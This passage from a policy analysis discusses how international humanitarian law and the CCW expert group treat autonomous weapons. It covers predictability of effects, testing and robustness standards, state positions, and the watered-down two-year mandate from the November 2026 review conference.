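| An unguided shell that lands within 100 metres of its aim point 95 percent of the time | Yes, within a known area | No, it will usually miss a single vehicle | It has no vision software |
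| A drone that hits its marked target on 98 of 100 flights, with no record of where the others went | Only for the successful flights | Yes | No |
| A searching drone whose detector answers "tank" for every picture | No, it attacks whatever it sees first | No | Yes |

In the last case, the weapon's effects, which are what matter under humanitarian law, are unpredictable even though the software's output is perfectly predictable. A robustness proof helps with predictability by limiting how much an opponent can influence the output, but foreseeing the effects also requires knowing what is in the search area, how often the software is wrong without interference, and where the weapon goes after an error.

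Reliability in past flights is no substitute for this knowledge either, because an opponent can arrange scenes that those flights never included. The ICRC proposed wording on representativeness for the paragraph on testing, and Mexico accepted it. This wording would address part of the problem.

The 2025 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by" international humanitarian law (IHL). How strict this rule is depends on how precisely a user must anticipate the effects. If the user had to anticipate the exact object hit, the rule would prohibit almost any weapon that searches for its own target. If it were enough to know that some vehicle within ten square kilometres will explode, the rule would prohibit hardly any weapon. The draft leaves the choice to existing law, which does not specify the precision required. It would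 therefore confirm a duty but give weapons reviewers little guidance on how to measure compliance.

### The case that existing law is enough

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce the humanitarian harm of war, and said each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. Turkey holds that the expert group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The American delegate praised the group's results but asked for more work on how existing rules apply, including exchanges between states about their own practice.

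The strongest point for this view is that the main duties already exist. A weapon that nobody can aim is unlawful today, whether a neural network or a faulty fin makes it miss. A treaty that repeated these duties would add little, and detailed technical rules could become outdated quickly. The claim about reduced harm could also be true, but it depends on which weapons are compared with which alternatives, and Russia's delegate offered no figures.

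Existing law is weaker on evidence. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and decides for itself how much testing is enough. Austria's delegate warned that this could produce a great many national interpretations. One army may conclude in good faith that 21 test attempts are enough while another requires 3,000, and the Protocol sets no standard for deciding which is right. A treaty could narrow this difference by specifying what a review must examine, such as known countermeasures, the failure rate and the weapon's behaviour after an error. The proposals so far lack this detail, so the case for having a treaty is stronger than the case for adopting their present wording.

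### What the experts adopted in September

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements in it are not binding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said they include prohibitions, requirements for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risks. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

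The wording on reliability was disputed until the end. In the draft of 3 September, the chair kept the disputed terms but clarified what they mean, according to a United Nations transcript. Peru's delegate then welcomed the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile's regretted that explainability no longer had equal status, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. In a later summary of the adopted report, In den Bosch mentions understanding a weapon's effects but gives no standard of reliability.

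The wording on testing was also general. The 2025 draft recommended tests that include "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". Ukraine strongly supported this and argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, a higher standard than its own published drone trials met. Britain wanted simulations only when necessary. After the adoption, France listed the technical characteristics of tests among the elements still missing. Neither the 2025 draft nor the summaries by the chair and France mention mathematical proof.

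The group also dropped a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. In den Bosch explained that some states rejected the binding word "shall", and that replacing it with "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Belgium and others regretted the paragraph's removal. Such a rule would have applied before a weapon reached the battlefield, when a failed test or verification can still prevent its use.

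The chair recorded that whether the elements cover a weapon depends on what the system can do, not on what its designers intended. A weapon that chooses objects from a category falls within the description, but one directed at a specific group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation, is treated differently. This resembles the distinction in Directive 3000.09. A drone that can work either way would seem to be covered on every flight, even if the pilot marks the target on most of them.

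### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. The number of states that had declared themselves ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the group's draft had grown from 42 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) to more than 70 by August 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, proposed that the conference begin formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press.

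The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block such a proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reports that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. Russia obstructed stricter limits and dragged out the talks, and the United States also opposed binding rules. ABC Color and Khaama Press add Israel to the opponents.

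After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties agreed on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". ABC Color's statement that the parties had opened formal negotiations is therefore too strong.

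Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch criticised the lack of steps towards new rules. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It had also spoken of "missed opportunities" after the previous review conference, when it expressed confidence that states would find a path to binding rules in the following year (ICRC, 2021).

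That history is a reason for caution about 2028, because the consensus rule has not changed and the states that blocked a negotiating mandate can also block a binding protocol. The experts could still make progress on evidence without a protocol. The United States has suggested subgroups for technical questions, and France wants more work on testing. An agreed list of what a weapons review should record about deception would be useful even if it did not become law.
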